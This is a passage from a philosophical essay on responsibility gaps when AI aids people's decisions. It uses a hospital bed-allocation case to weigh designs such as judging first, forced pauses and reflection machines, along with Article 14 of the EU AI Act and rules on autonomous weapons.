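Daniel Tigard takes the first position in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Bleher and Braun (2022) summarise one of his examples in *Diffused responsibility*. People hold owners responsible for damage their pets do, even if the owner had no direct control over the animal and could not have foreseen the harm. Tigard concludes that assigning responsibility in such cases is not unusual, because responsibility takes many forms. The example works better for liability than for blame, because an owner who has trained and restrained a gentle dog must pay for an unforeseeable bite but hardly deserves resentment for it.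 Matthias invited this reply by treating moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, lists Peter Königs among those who argue that gaps are not a problem, which is compatible with their existing, although Königs is sometimes grouped with Tigard. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they make these gaps possible. This idea has some appeal when two patients have equally good claims to a bed and any choice will haunt whoever makes it, but none when someone ought to have corrected a false entry in a record.

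Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller also accept some responsibility gaps. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took proper care, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what proper care means for AI, and that the proposal seems to leave the decision to technical experts. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what is reasonable. The objection is fair, but it concerns who should set the standard and does not refute the claim that people sometimes die without anyone being to blame.

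### The machine as a supervised agent

Nyholm questions the assumption that machines act on their own. He distinguishes several grades of agency. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket already pursues a goal. A more advanced agent pursues its goals within rules, and it may do so under an authority who can stop it or take over. A fully responsible agent also understands criticism and can defend its conduct or change it. Nyholm thinks most current systems, including self-driving cars, are best understood as acting under human authority, as partners in a collaboration that people start, supervise and manage. He therefore sees much less room for a responsibility gap than Matthias and Sparrow did.

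This seems right about decision aids, which affect what happens only if someone acts on their output. But an institution can call someone a supervisor even if she is unable to supervise. Nyholm contrasts two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and the company admitted "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car, and Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Whether that was true depends on what the customer could see and do.

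### Too many responsible people

Kiener thinks the problem is an abundance of responsibility, in the sense of answerability. A person who is answerable owes others an explanation or justification of what she did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she was not at fault.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to introduce agent-regret, the sorrow of someone who wishes he had not been the one to cause something, which a bystander cannot feel. Kiener uses it to argue that the driver must answer to the family. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would disrespect them. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if they already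 know that he did. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father cannot take his children to the beach as he promised, his reason for taking them remains, and he should do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a duty to protect pedestrians, and now that one is dead, the next best thing is to answer to the family.

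With AI, many people are in the driver's position. Kiener imagines a car whose software speeds up when its sensors detect clear conditions, but sometimes mistakes a short break in the fog for clear conditions. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. The engineer and the owner must both answer for it, and so may the testers, regulators and designers who contributed. Kiener borrows from Michael Zimmerman the point that responsibility is not divided like a pie, so involving more people does not make any of them less responsible. If two gunmen each fire a fatal shot, neither is less responsible because the other also fired.

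Kiener concludes that the real difficulty is a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold everybody answerable and unjust to pick out a few. He may overstate the impracticality, since public inquiries regularly question dozens of witnesses. David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable at all, because the death does not reflect the driver's judgement. The driver's duty to speak to the family might simply follow from having caused the death, without making him responsible for it. And if being responsible means being a proper target of praise or blame, Matthias and Kiener could both be right, since perhaps nobody deserves blame but many people still owe an answer. Kiener replies that those who still see a gap must say what they need blame for once a fair practice of answering is in place. An honest answer would probably matter a great deal to most families, but it would not replace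 blame where someone had been careless, and Kiener allows for that.

Bleher and Braun reach a similar position about medicine. They discuss a "digital tumour board", software trained on doctors' earlier decisions that scores the treatment options for breast cancer. If it gives bad advice, responsibility could lie with its developers, the company that sells it, the hospital, the senior physician or the doctor who treated the patient. They think a gap arises when people handle this spread of responsibility badly, as when everyone in a crowd waits for somebody else to help.

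One reply to the responsibility gap is that someone can voluntarily take responsibility. David Enoch holds that the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident, but that he can and should *take* responsibility by an act of will. (Fischer uses "taking responsibility" in a different sense.) Kiener earlier applied this idea to autonomous weapons. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility by announcing it. Kiener now answers that the person was answerable all along, and that by taking responsibility she allows others to turn to her without treating her unfairly. This fits a medical director who tells the family, "This was our system, and I will find out what happened." Taking responsibility does not make her blameworthy if she wasn't already. A hospital also should not encourage its most junior doctor to take responsibility, since that could shield people who were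 at fault.

Agent-regret also fits the duty doctor's situation. Because she gave the bed to the man, she would have reason to feel worse about the death than a colleague who only heard the story, even if an inquiry found that she had done nothing wrong. It would be false to tell her that the death had nothing to do with her, but her regret is not evidence of guilt.

### Three test cases

In each of the following cases, the overseer's responsibility depends on what she could do and know when she chose. If she lacked some essential ability or knowledge, the next question is who removed it. She may have done so herself earlier.

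Suppose first that the aid hides the woman and gives the doctor a single button, which assigns the bed to the man. The doctor can still refuse, as the overseers could in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, but then the bed stays empty until morning. The lack of an alternative does not by itself excuse her. If Fischer is right, a doctor who compared both patients and wanted the man to have the bed for good reasons of her own is responsible for giving it to him, even though she could not have chosen the woman on the screen. But an overseer with one button has usually compared nothing and has decided only that the man should have the bed rather than nobody. She is right to approve that, and she is responsible for it. Whoever set the threshold that removed the woman, perhaps months earlier, is responsible for excluding her from consideration. If the doctor knows that the woman is waiting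 two doors away and that a consultant could assign the bed by hand, the doctor has an option that the screen does not show, and she is responsible for not using it.

Now suppose that the aid reserves the bed for the man unless the doctor cancels within four seconds, the shorter of the limits that Salatino and colleagues gave their cadets and officers. In that time she could notice that the aid had given the bed to a patient who had died that evening, but she could not compare two records or telephone a relative. The limit therefore removes her control over mistakes that take longer to recognise, such as an outdated diagnosis. Responsibility for such a mistake moves to whoever chose the limit, unless the emergency left no more time. An incoming missile may leave only four seconds, but assigning an empty bed allows longer.

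The default also matters, because if the reservation stands after four seconds of silence, a doctor who is still thinking has not approved it. She may still be responsible because of an earlier choice. If she had worked with the limit for weeks, she could have made it a rule to cancel whenever she had not seen both patients, or told the director that the limit was unworkable. If she did neither, she is rather like the pilot who took off without checking her equipment. A doctor who first encountered the limit that night had no chance to do either.

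In the third case, the doctor has a whole afternoon to decide which of two patients should have a place on a rehabilitation ward. She reads the aid's ranking at noon, visits both patients, and chooses the one ranked first. She believes that she has made up her own mind, but without the ranking she would have chosen the other. She is still fully responsible, because she had the authority, time and means to check, and she knew that rankings can be wrong. The ranking may explain why she noticed some facts and overlooked others, but it did not prevent her from noticing the rest. If the aid had withheld something she had no way to discover, however, she would have lacked knowledge through no fault of her own. If its makers had secretly built it to favour patients with a particular insurer, she would have grounds to disown the process behind her choice, as victims of subliminal persuasion do. In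 either case, the blame would move to the people who built the aid that way.

Someone might object that even these exceptions are too generous. Parents, teachers and senior colleagues have always shaped what a doctor notices, often without her realising it, and nobody has excused her for that reason. If such influence were an excuse, almost everyone would have one for almost everything they did. The evidence on advice gives this objection some support, since neither Wolff nor Tossell's team found a clear difference between machine and human advisers.

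The objection is right that influence alone excuses nobody, but human advisers have sometimes given people an excuse. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle is not to blame if she had no reason to doubt the label. Her blameless ignorance excuses her, and it would excuse her equally if a machine had printed the label. So the same standard should apply to human and machine advisers, though it may give different results in practice. The doctor can ask a colleague why he prefers the man, and she may know from years of working with him that he is too gloomy about older patients, but she may know nothing comparable about the aid. A colleague is also to blame for his own careless advice, whereas an aid cannot be, so one has to look to the people who built or bought it. A slight bias in the aid may have affected thousands of decisions. If responsibility is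 not a fixed amount to be divided among people, their responsibility does not reduce the doctor's.

The duty doctor's case falls between the second and the third. She had a few minutes and could have made the telephone call, but she was tired, had good reason to be quick and saw nothing on her screen to make her doubt the diagnosis. These circumstances reduce her responsibility for the mistake but do not remove it. If the director knew that withdrawn diagnoses stayed on the list and warned nobody, the director is more to blame than the doctor.

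### When feeling less responsible is an evasion

Someone who feels less responsible after a machine helps her may or may not be right. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites research in which people tended to feel less agency when they saw an AI as more of an agent, even though they had as much control as before. People who see an AI this way also tend to shift blame to it.

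A doctor's feeling that a decision is not hers is a symptom of lost control if it responds to something that would limit anyone in her place, such as an option the screen removed or a fact she could not have found. A doctor who says the four-second reservations no longer feel like her decisions is largely right, and the hospital should treat her remark as a fault report. One would expect her to say the same about reservations that turned out well, and to say it before anyone was harmed.

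A doctor's feeling that the aid is really making the decisions is an evasion if she had the time and means to find out more and the feeling helps her avoid doing so. The people who turned the dial towards "maximize profit" are a fairly clear case of evasion. In a hospital, one sign would be that a doctor takes the credit when a patient recovers but mentions the aid only when one dies. Another would be that she refuses to know more. Suppose the hospital added a date and a source beside each diagnosis, and she hid that column because it slowed her down. If she then felt that the aid was really making the decisions, she would have helped to bring that about.

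The cadets who saw the coloured scale may have felt less responsible because they thought of responsibility as a fixed amount, part of which now belonged to whoever made the scale. They had lost no control, and there is no sign that they were avoiding anything. If they did think this, it was an honest mistake, and pointing it out to them might be enough.

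## Designs and rules meant to keep the person deciding

Besides telling the duty doctor that the decision is hers, a hospital can change what the aid shows her, when she sees it and what she has to do before anyone gets the bed. Most of these designs are meant to keep her noticing and weighing moral reasons. The table shows how five of them might work in the intensive-care unit.

| Arrangement | What the doctor experiences | What it protects |
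|---|---|---|
| Judging first | She enters her own choice and a reason before the ranking appears | Her own weighing of the reasons |
| Forced pause | She cannot confirm for a minute after the ranking appears | Time to weigh, and to act on a doubt |
| Reflection machine | The software questions her choice and recommends nothing | Noticing what she has overlooked, and owning the choice |
| Consequences side by side | She sees what each choice may do to each patient, without a ranking | Noticing what is at stake, and weighing it |
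| Removing only bad options | The aid hides patients whom the bed could not help, and she chooses among the rest | The choice between defensible options |

### Judging before seeing the advice

In Fogliato's study, veterinary radiologists followed an AI less often if they had first recorded their own answers. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) reported two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which people had support from a supposed AI when judging defendants accused of various crimes. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves.

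Psychologists call measures that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing". In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of them on 199 people choosing ingredients for healthier meals. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice than when they saw the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that helped most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

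Forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In hospitals, the measures may therefore be least effective for the staff who most need them.

Judging first also makes agreement between the doctor and the aid more informative. If she is right 72% of the time and the aid 90%, as in the earlier example about disagreement, the probability that an answer they share is right is

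(0.72 × 0.90) / (0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96

If the doctor merely copies the aid, their agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.90. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for keeping the two judgements independent and combining them afterwards. One way is to accept any answer they agree on and ask a second doctor when they disagree. If the aid and both doctors are each right 80% of the time, this gives the right answer about 90% of the time.

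However, the calculation assumes that the duty doctor and her aid make mistakes independently. Both read the same record, so the aid's agreement might have reassured her without good reason. To make the two judgements more independent, she would have to examine the patients before reading the summary.

The main drawback is that people may become attached to their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had first given an answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. If a person had an even chance of switching, one more point of confidence would correspond to a chance of about 37%. The association held after the researchers adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence seems to make people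 resist good advice as well as bad. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the sample was small.

People can also commit themselves to a standard rather than an answer. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research workflow in which human reviewers make decisions at fixed checkpoints before they can see the resulting estimates. Similarly, before the doctor learns which patient would benefit most, she could record that the bed should go to that patient. It would then be harder for her to choose a principle just to favour the patient she already prefers. The workflow reduced failures in AI-assisted research, but the study did not observe how long the reviewers spent at each checkpoint or what they considered.

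### Forced pauses

A pause is useful if people follow a machine because they lack time, and there is some evidence that they do. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people who trust an assistant highly are more likely to accept its mistakes, and reports that inserting pauses when trust was high made them less likely to do so.

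The military evidence is less encouraging. Salatino's team found no sign that cadets and officers relied more on an AI when they had 4 seconds to decide than when they had 15, so a few extra seconds might not help either. Rehren analysed 68 studies and found that extra time does not reliably change people's answers to moral dilemmas. A doctor who spends a minute looking at the same summary has time to think but gets no new information. A pause long enough to telephone the woman's daughter would help more, but a patient who is getting worse may not be able to wait.

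Pausing only when the doctor seems too trusting would take less time than pausing before every decision. But the hospital would have to measure her trust, and she might come to treat the pause as a warning. She would then be more likely to rely on the aid whenever no pause appeared.

### Machines that ask questions

Pim Haselager and colleagues have proposed a "reflection machine", which asks users about their decision rather than recommending one. It might ask the doctor which finding would change her mind, or how she knows that the woman has heart failure. The second question could have saved the woman's place in the unit, and the machine could ask it without knowing that the diagnosis is wrong.

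*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on a related design, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance on an AI and made predictions about diabetes more accurate. Because participants received both, the experiment does not show how much guided reflection helped by itself.

*PerspectiveCoach* (2026) tested a tool that encourages software developers to reflect on the ethics of their designs. Developers rated it 4.74 out of 5 on average for helping them consider other perspectives, including users' needs and ethical concerns. Such ratings show that people liked the questions and felt they had thought more widely, but a developer can feel this way and still make the same mistake.

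A machine's contribution is easier to see if people first write down everything they can think of. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) asked 62 people facing major decisions in their own lives to write until they had nothing to add, and only then to talk with a conversational agent. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compared two agents designed to avoid telling people what to do. One kept a profile of each user's thinking and used it to decide whether to ask about something new or pursue a point the user had already raised. A hospital could adapt either method to find out whether questions lead doctors to check facts they would otherwise have missed.

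Asking good questions is hard. *Reflective Computing* (2026) reviewed 22 systems built mainly to make users reflect and found that only 8 helped people go beyond describing their experience. Questions can also influence the doctor without recommending anything, for example if the machine asks three times about the woman's age and never about her husband. And after a hundred nights of the same question, the doctor may answer it as automatically as she once clicked "confirm".

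### Showing what each choice may lead to

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people supervise a simulated firefighting robot as it searched burning offices for victims. Some decisions had moral stakes, such as whether to send in firefighters to rescue someone. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each of these was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and kept the decision or handed it to the person accordingly. The team had based the formulas on ratings by 54 people and advice from Rotterdam firefighters. For a rescue in a building hotter than the safety threshold, with the victim far from the source of the fire, the estimate is

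M = 6.47 − 0.05R

where R is the number of minutes before the building collapses. With 40 minutes left, M is 4.47, and with 20 minutes left it is 5.47. Every participant worked with two robots. One handed over decisions that scored above 3.5 and the other only those above 5, so at 40 minutes the first would hand over the rescue decision and the second would keep it. Participants could always take a decision back, or give one to the robot.

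Some participants saw only the robot's estimate and its allocation. Others also saw how much each fact, such as the temperature, had contributed to the estimate. A third group, which saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, took back more decisions than the other groups. The difference seemed to grow when the more autonomous robot kept highly sensitive decisions for itself. Overall, though, the link between the type of explanation and what people did was weak (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1).

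Verhagen and colleagues also calculated a score for meaningful human control, equal to the lowest of five measures that included how well participants understood the robot and how responsible they thought they were. The type of explanation had no significant effect on this score. The score averaged 51% with the robot that handed over 71% of decisions and 47% with the one that handed over 19%, a small but significant difference. Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the robots, so people can apparently lose most of the decisions in a task without realising it.

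The team concludes that people take on more moral responsibility when they see possible consequences. Participants did take on more decisions, but the experiment does not show that they decided better, since most people rescued every victim regardless of what they saw. Salatino's cadets felt less responsible when a coloured scale showed them the risk to their allies. Seeing consequences may therefore make people more willing to step in without making them feel more responsible.

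Who writes the list of consequences also matters. Verhagen's team wrote its list by hand, using its knowledge of the task. A hospital's list would repeat any errors in the record, and it might include the woman's poor chances but not her disabled husband. Setting survival, waiting time and dependants side by side would at least show the doctor that she has to weigh them, though the list would take her longer to read than a ranking.

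Information is most useful when it makes checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task without it. A date and a source beside "heart failure" would probably help the duty doctor more than a page about how the aid calculates survival.

### Removing only bad options

An aid can also rule out poor choices and leave the others unranked. In 2024, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez tested this with 2,751 people who classified pictures. Their system produced a shortlist likely to contain the right answer, and people who had to choose from it did better than those who could also choose something else. In 2025, Straitouri and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. Players whose system narrowed their possible actions did about 30% better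 than those who played without help, and slightly better than the AI by itself.

These are impressive results for tasks that have a right answer or a score. The 2024 finding also suggests that a right to override has a drawback, because some people use it to replace good options with bad ones. Allocating a bed is different because reasonable people disagree about which options are bad. A system can hide patients who cannot benefit from intensive care without removing any choice the doctor has reason to make, but hiding everyone below a survival threshold settles a moral question before she sees it. If the woman's record is wrong, nothing on the screen will reveal the error.

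In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, felt responsibility dropped clearly only when a single option remained, which suggests that a filter should leave at least two options. A safer design would show the excluded patients in grey, with the reason for excluding each one and a way to restore them. This would protect less against the doctor's own mistakes but give the doctor a chance to catch the aid's mistakes.

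### What Article 14 assumes about overseers

Laws usually specify what an overseer must be able to do, but rarely prescribe any of these designs, leaving that choice to whoever builds or uses the system. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* divides control into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene. Opaque software undermines understanding, too many cases leave too little time, and an irreversible act removes the chance to intervene. This division is useful for testing such rules, because a rule that protects only one of the three does not secure effective control.

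Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include some that prioritise emergency patients, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

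None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 14, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the dates that replace 2 August 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into products from 2 August 2028. The date for the doctor's aid depends on whether it counts as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

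The article's assumption that awareness of automation bias helps people resist it is doubtful. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more positive about measures that give people accurate expectations of a system or counteract their mental shortcuts, but says that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability. If so, a warning in the manual will reduce the bias less than changing the screen or the workload. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier have criticised the Act for concentrating on what providers do when the bias also depends on where and how people use a system.

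Article 14 provides more strongly for the capacity to intervene than for understanding or time. But the power to override gives the doctor only regulative control, and Fischer thinks responsibility requires guidance control. Article 14 also covers understanding in some detail, and another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article sets a minimum time for oversight.

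Time can be the hardest of the three to provide. Twenty seconds for each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked comes to about 206 hours. Twenty minutes each would take more than 12,000 hours, or about 154 working days for ten officers on eight-hour shifts. An institution that cannot provide that much time has to consider fewer cases, hire more people or accept that nobody really checks. The word "effectively" might allow a court to find that twenty seconds is too little. Without such a ruling, a hospital could give a trained doctor a working override button but no time to work out whether to use it.

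### Judgement over the use of force

The January 2023 version of the US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, once before development and again before use.

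In a 2018 paper for the United Nations expert group, the United States explained that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. People may exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon, when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. The directive is thus based on the assumption that good judgement can come well before an attack, as Wood argues, and it does not depend on an overseer who stays alert for hours.

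A commander who knows a weapon's limits and confines it to a stretch of open sea for an hour may satisfy both the directive and the tracing condition, even though nobody approves individual targets. But the directive's term "appropriate" sets no minimum for what a commander must know about a particular attack. Compliance would secure the conditions for responsibility only if the officials who review the weapon interpret the term strictly. The requirements for testing and training make this more likely than simply requiring a human in the loop would.

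International rules are less settled. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. A campaign group had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the convention's members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed.

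The dispute was over a few words in the group's mandate. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a late draft would have had the group "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Under the final text, the group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty and considers the result a defeat, while the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The previous mandate, quoted by UNODA (2025), required only "a set of elements of an instrument". The states have therefore moved from discussing the parts of an instrument to drafting one, but any of them can still block the result.

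A mandate to draft rules does not by itself secure responsibility or even a person's presence, since both depend on what the instrument will contain. The International Committee of the Red Cross responded to the outcome by repeating its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting where, for how long and against what the rest may operate. Unlike a requirement for someone to press a button, such limits would help a commander foresee what a weapon will do.

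### Whether oversight makes poor systems respectable

In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require of them, such as recognising which recommendations are wrong, and that the policies therefore give faulty systems unearned legitimacy. An agency can buy a poor system, defend it by pointing to the official who signs each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

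Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Applied to the hospital, this would mean testing whether tired doctors can spot outdated diagnoses on this particular screen before relying on them to do so.

His first criticism may be too sweeping. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child abuse hotline where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had access to other information about the family, which the duty doctor could also have obtained by telephone. This suggests that oversight can work when people have independent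 evidence, but doesn't show that it usually works.

Oversight also has purposes other than catching errors. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, distinguishes five purposes and argues that each calls for a different institutional design. For example, a claimant may want an official to hear her case because this respects her dignity, even if the official is no more accurate than the software. But an official who spends twenty seconds on the file shows her little respect, so this argument for oversight supports careful review rather than just a signature.

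Green's second criticism still holds despite these replies. Even if overseers are useful, an agency may treat their presence as a substitute for fixing the system. Requirements on the system itself reduce this danger, and the AI Act contains some, including rules on data quality, accuracy and risk management. An institutional review panel can approve a system as carelessly as a doctor can approve a ranking, but it can demand evidence from thousands of cases, while the doctor sees only the two patients in front of her.

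### When the machine checks the person

Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, propose that a person should decide and an AI should check the decision, reversing the usual roles. They argue partly from an experiment in which people watched the start of simulated moon landings and predicted whether each would succeed. Participants correctly predicted the outcome of 68% of landings by a human pilot and 58% of those by an AI, and they did not realise they were worse at predicting the AI. This supports the proposal because people who cannot tell when a machine is about to fail are poorly placed to supervise it.

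Christen and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a drone carrying a bomb towards a stadium. Defenders can bring it down, but the bomb may kill people wherever it falls. In the usual arrangement, an AI chooses a crash site and an operator may veto it. The AI picks a park with few people in it, the hurried operator agrees, and the bomb kills children at a kindergarten party. The operator then takes the blame for a choice he could hardly have second-guessed, which makes him what they call a "moral scapegoat".

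In the reversed arrangement, the AI first provides information, such as the drone's predicted path and possible crash sites, without recommending anything. The operator looks at who is in the park and chooses another site. The AI intervenes only if it detects signs of stress or a clear mistake. In this case, it warns that more people will die there, and the operator makes the final decision. Christen and colleagues think that others can fairly hold him responsible because he chose first and for his own reasons.

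The example favours their proposal because the operator checks the park in only one version. Someone under equal pressure might skip the check in both. The AI's objection is also advice, in this case bad advice, and it comes when he has least time to resist it. The reversal does ensure that he forms a view before the machine recommends anything, which Agudo's experiments suggest makes people less vulnerable to its errors.

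The proposal also gives the AI a veto to prevent obvious human errors. The veto is in effect a strong warning if the operator can override it, but otherwise he no longer controls the outcome. Christen and colleagues leave open when people should be able to override it. They also accept that the AI would have to predict human mistakes at least as well as other people do, and that its interventions might add to the stress they are meant to relieve. Verhagen and colleagues warn that a responsibility gap could arise if the supervising AI intervened and did something wrong.

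The reversed arrangement would help the duty doctor only if the program checking her decision had different information from hers. When she chooses the man, a program that reads the same list of diagnoses flags no problem. A program that compared the list with the specialists' letters could flag that the diagnosis was out of date. She could then look at the woman again and decide for herself.
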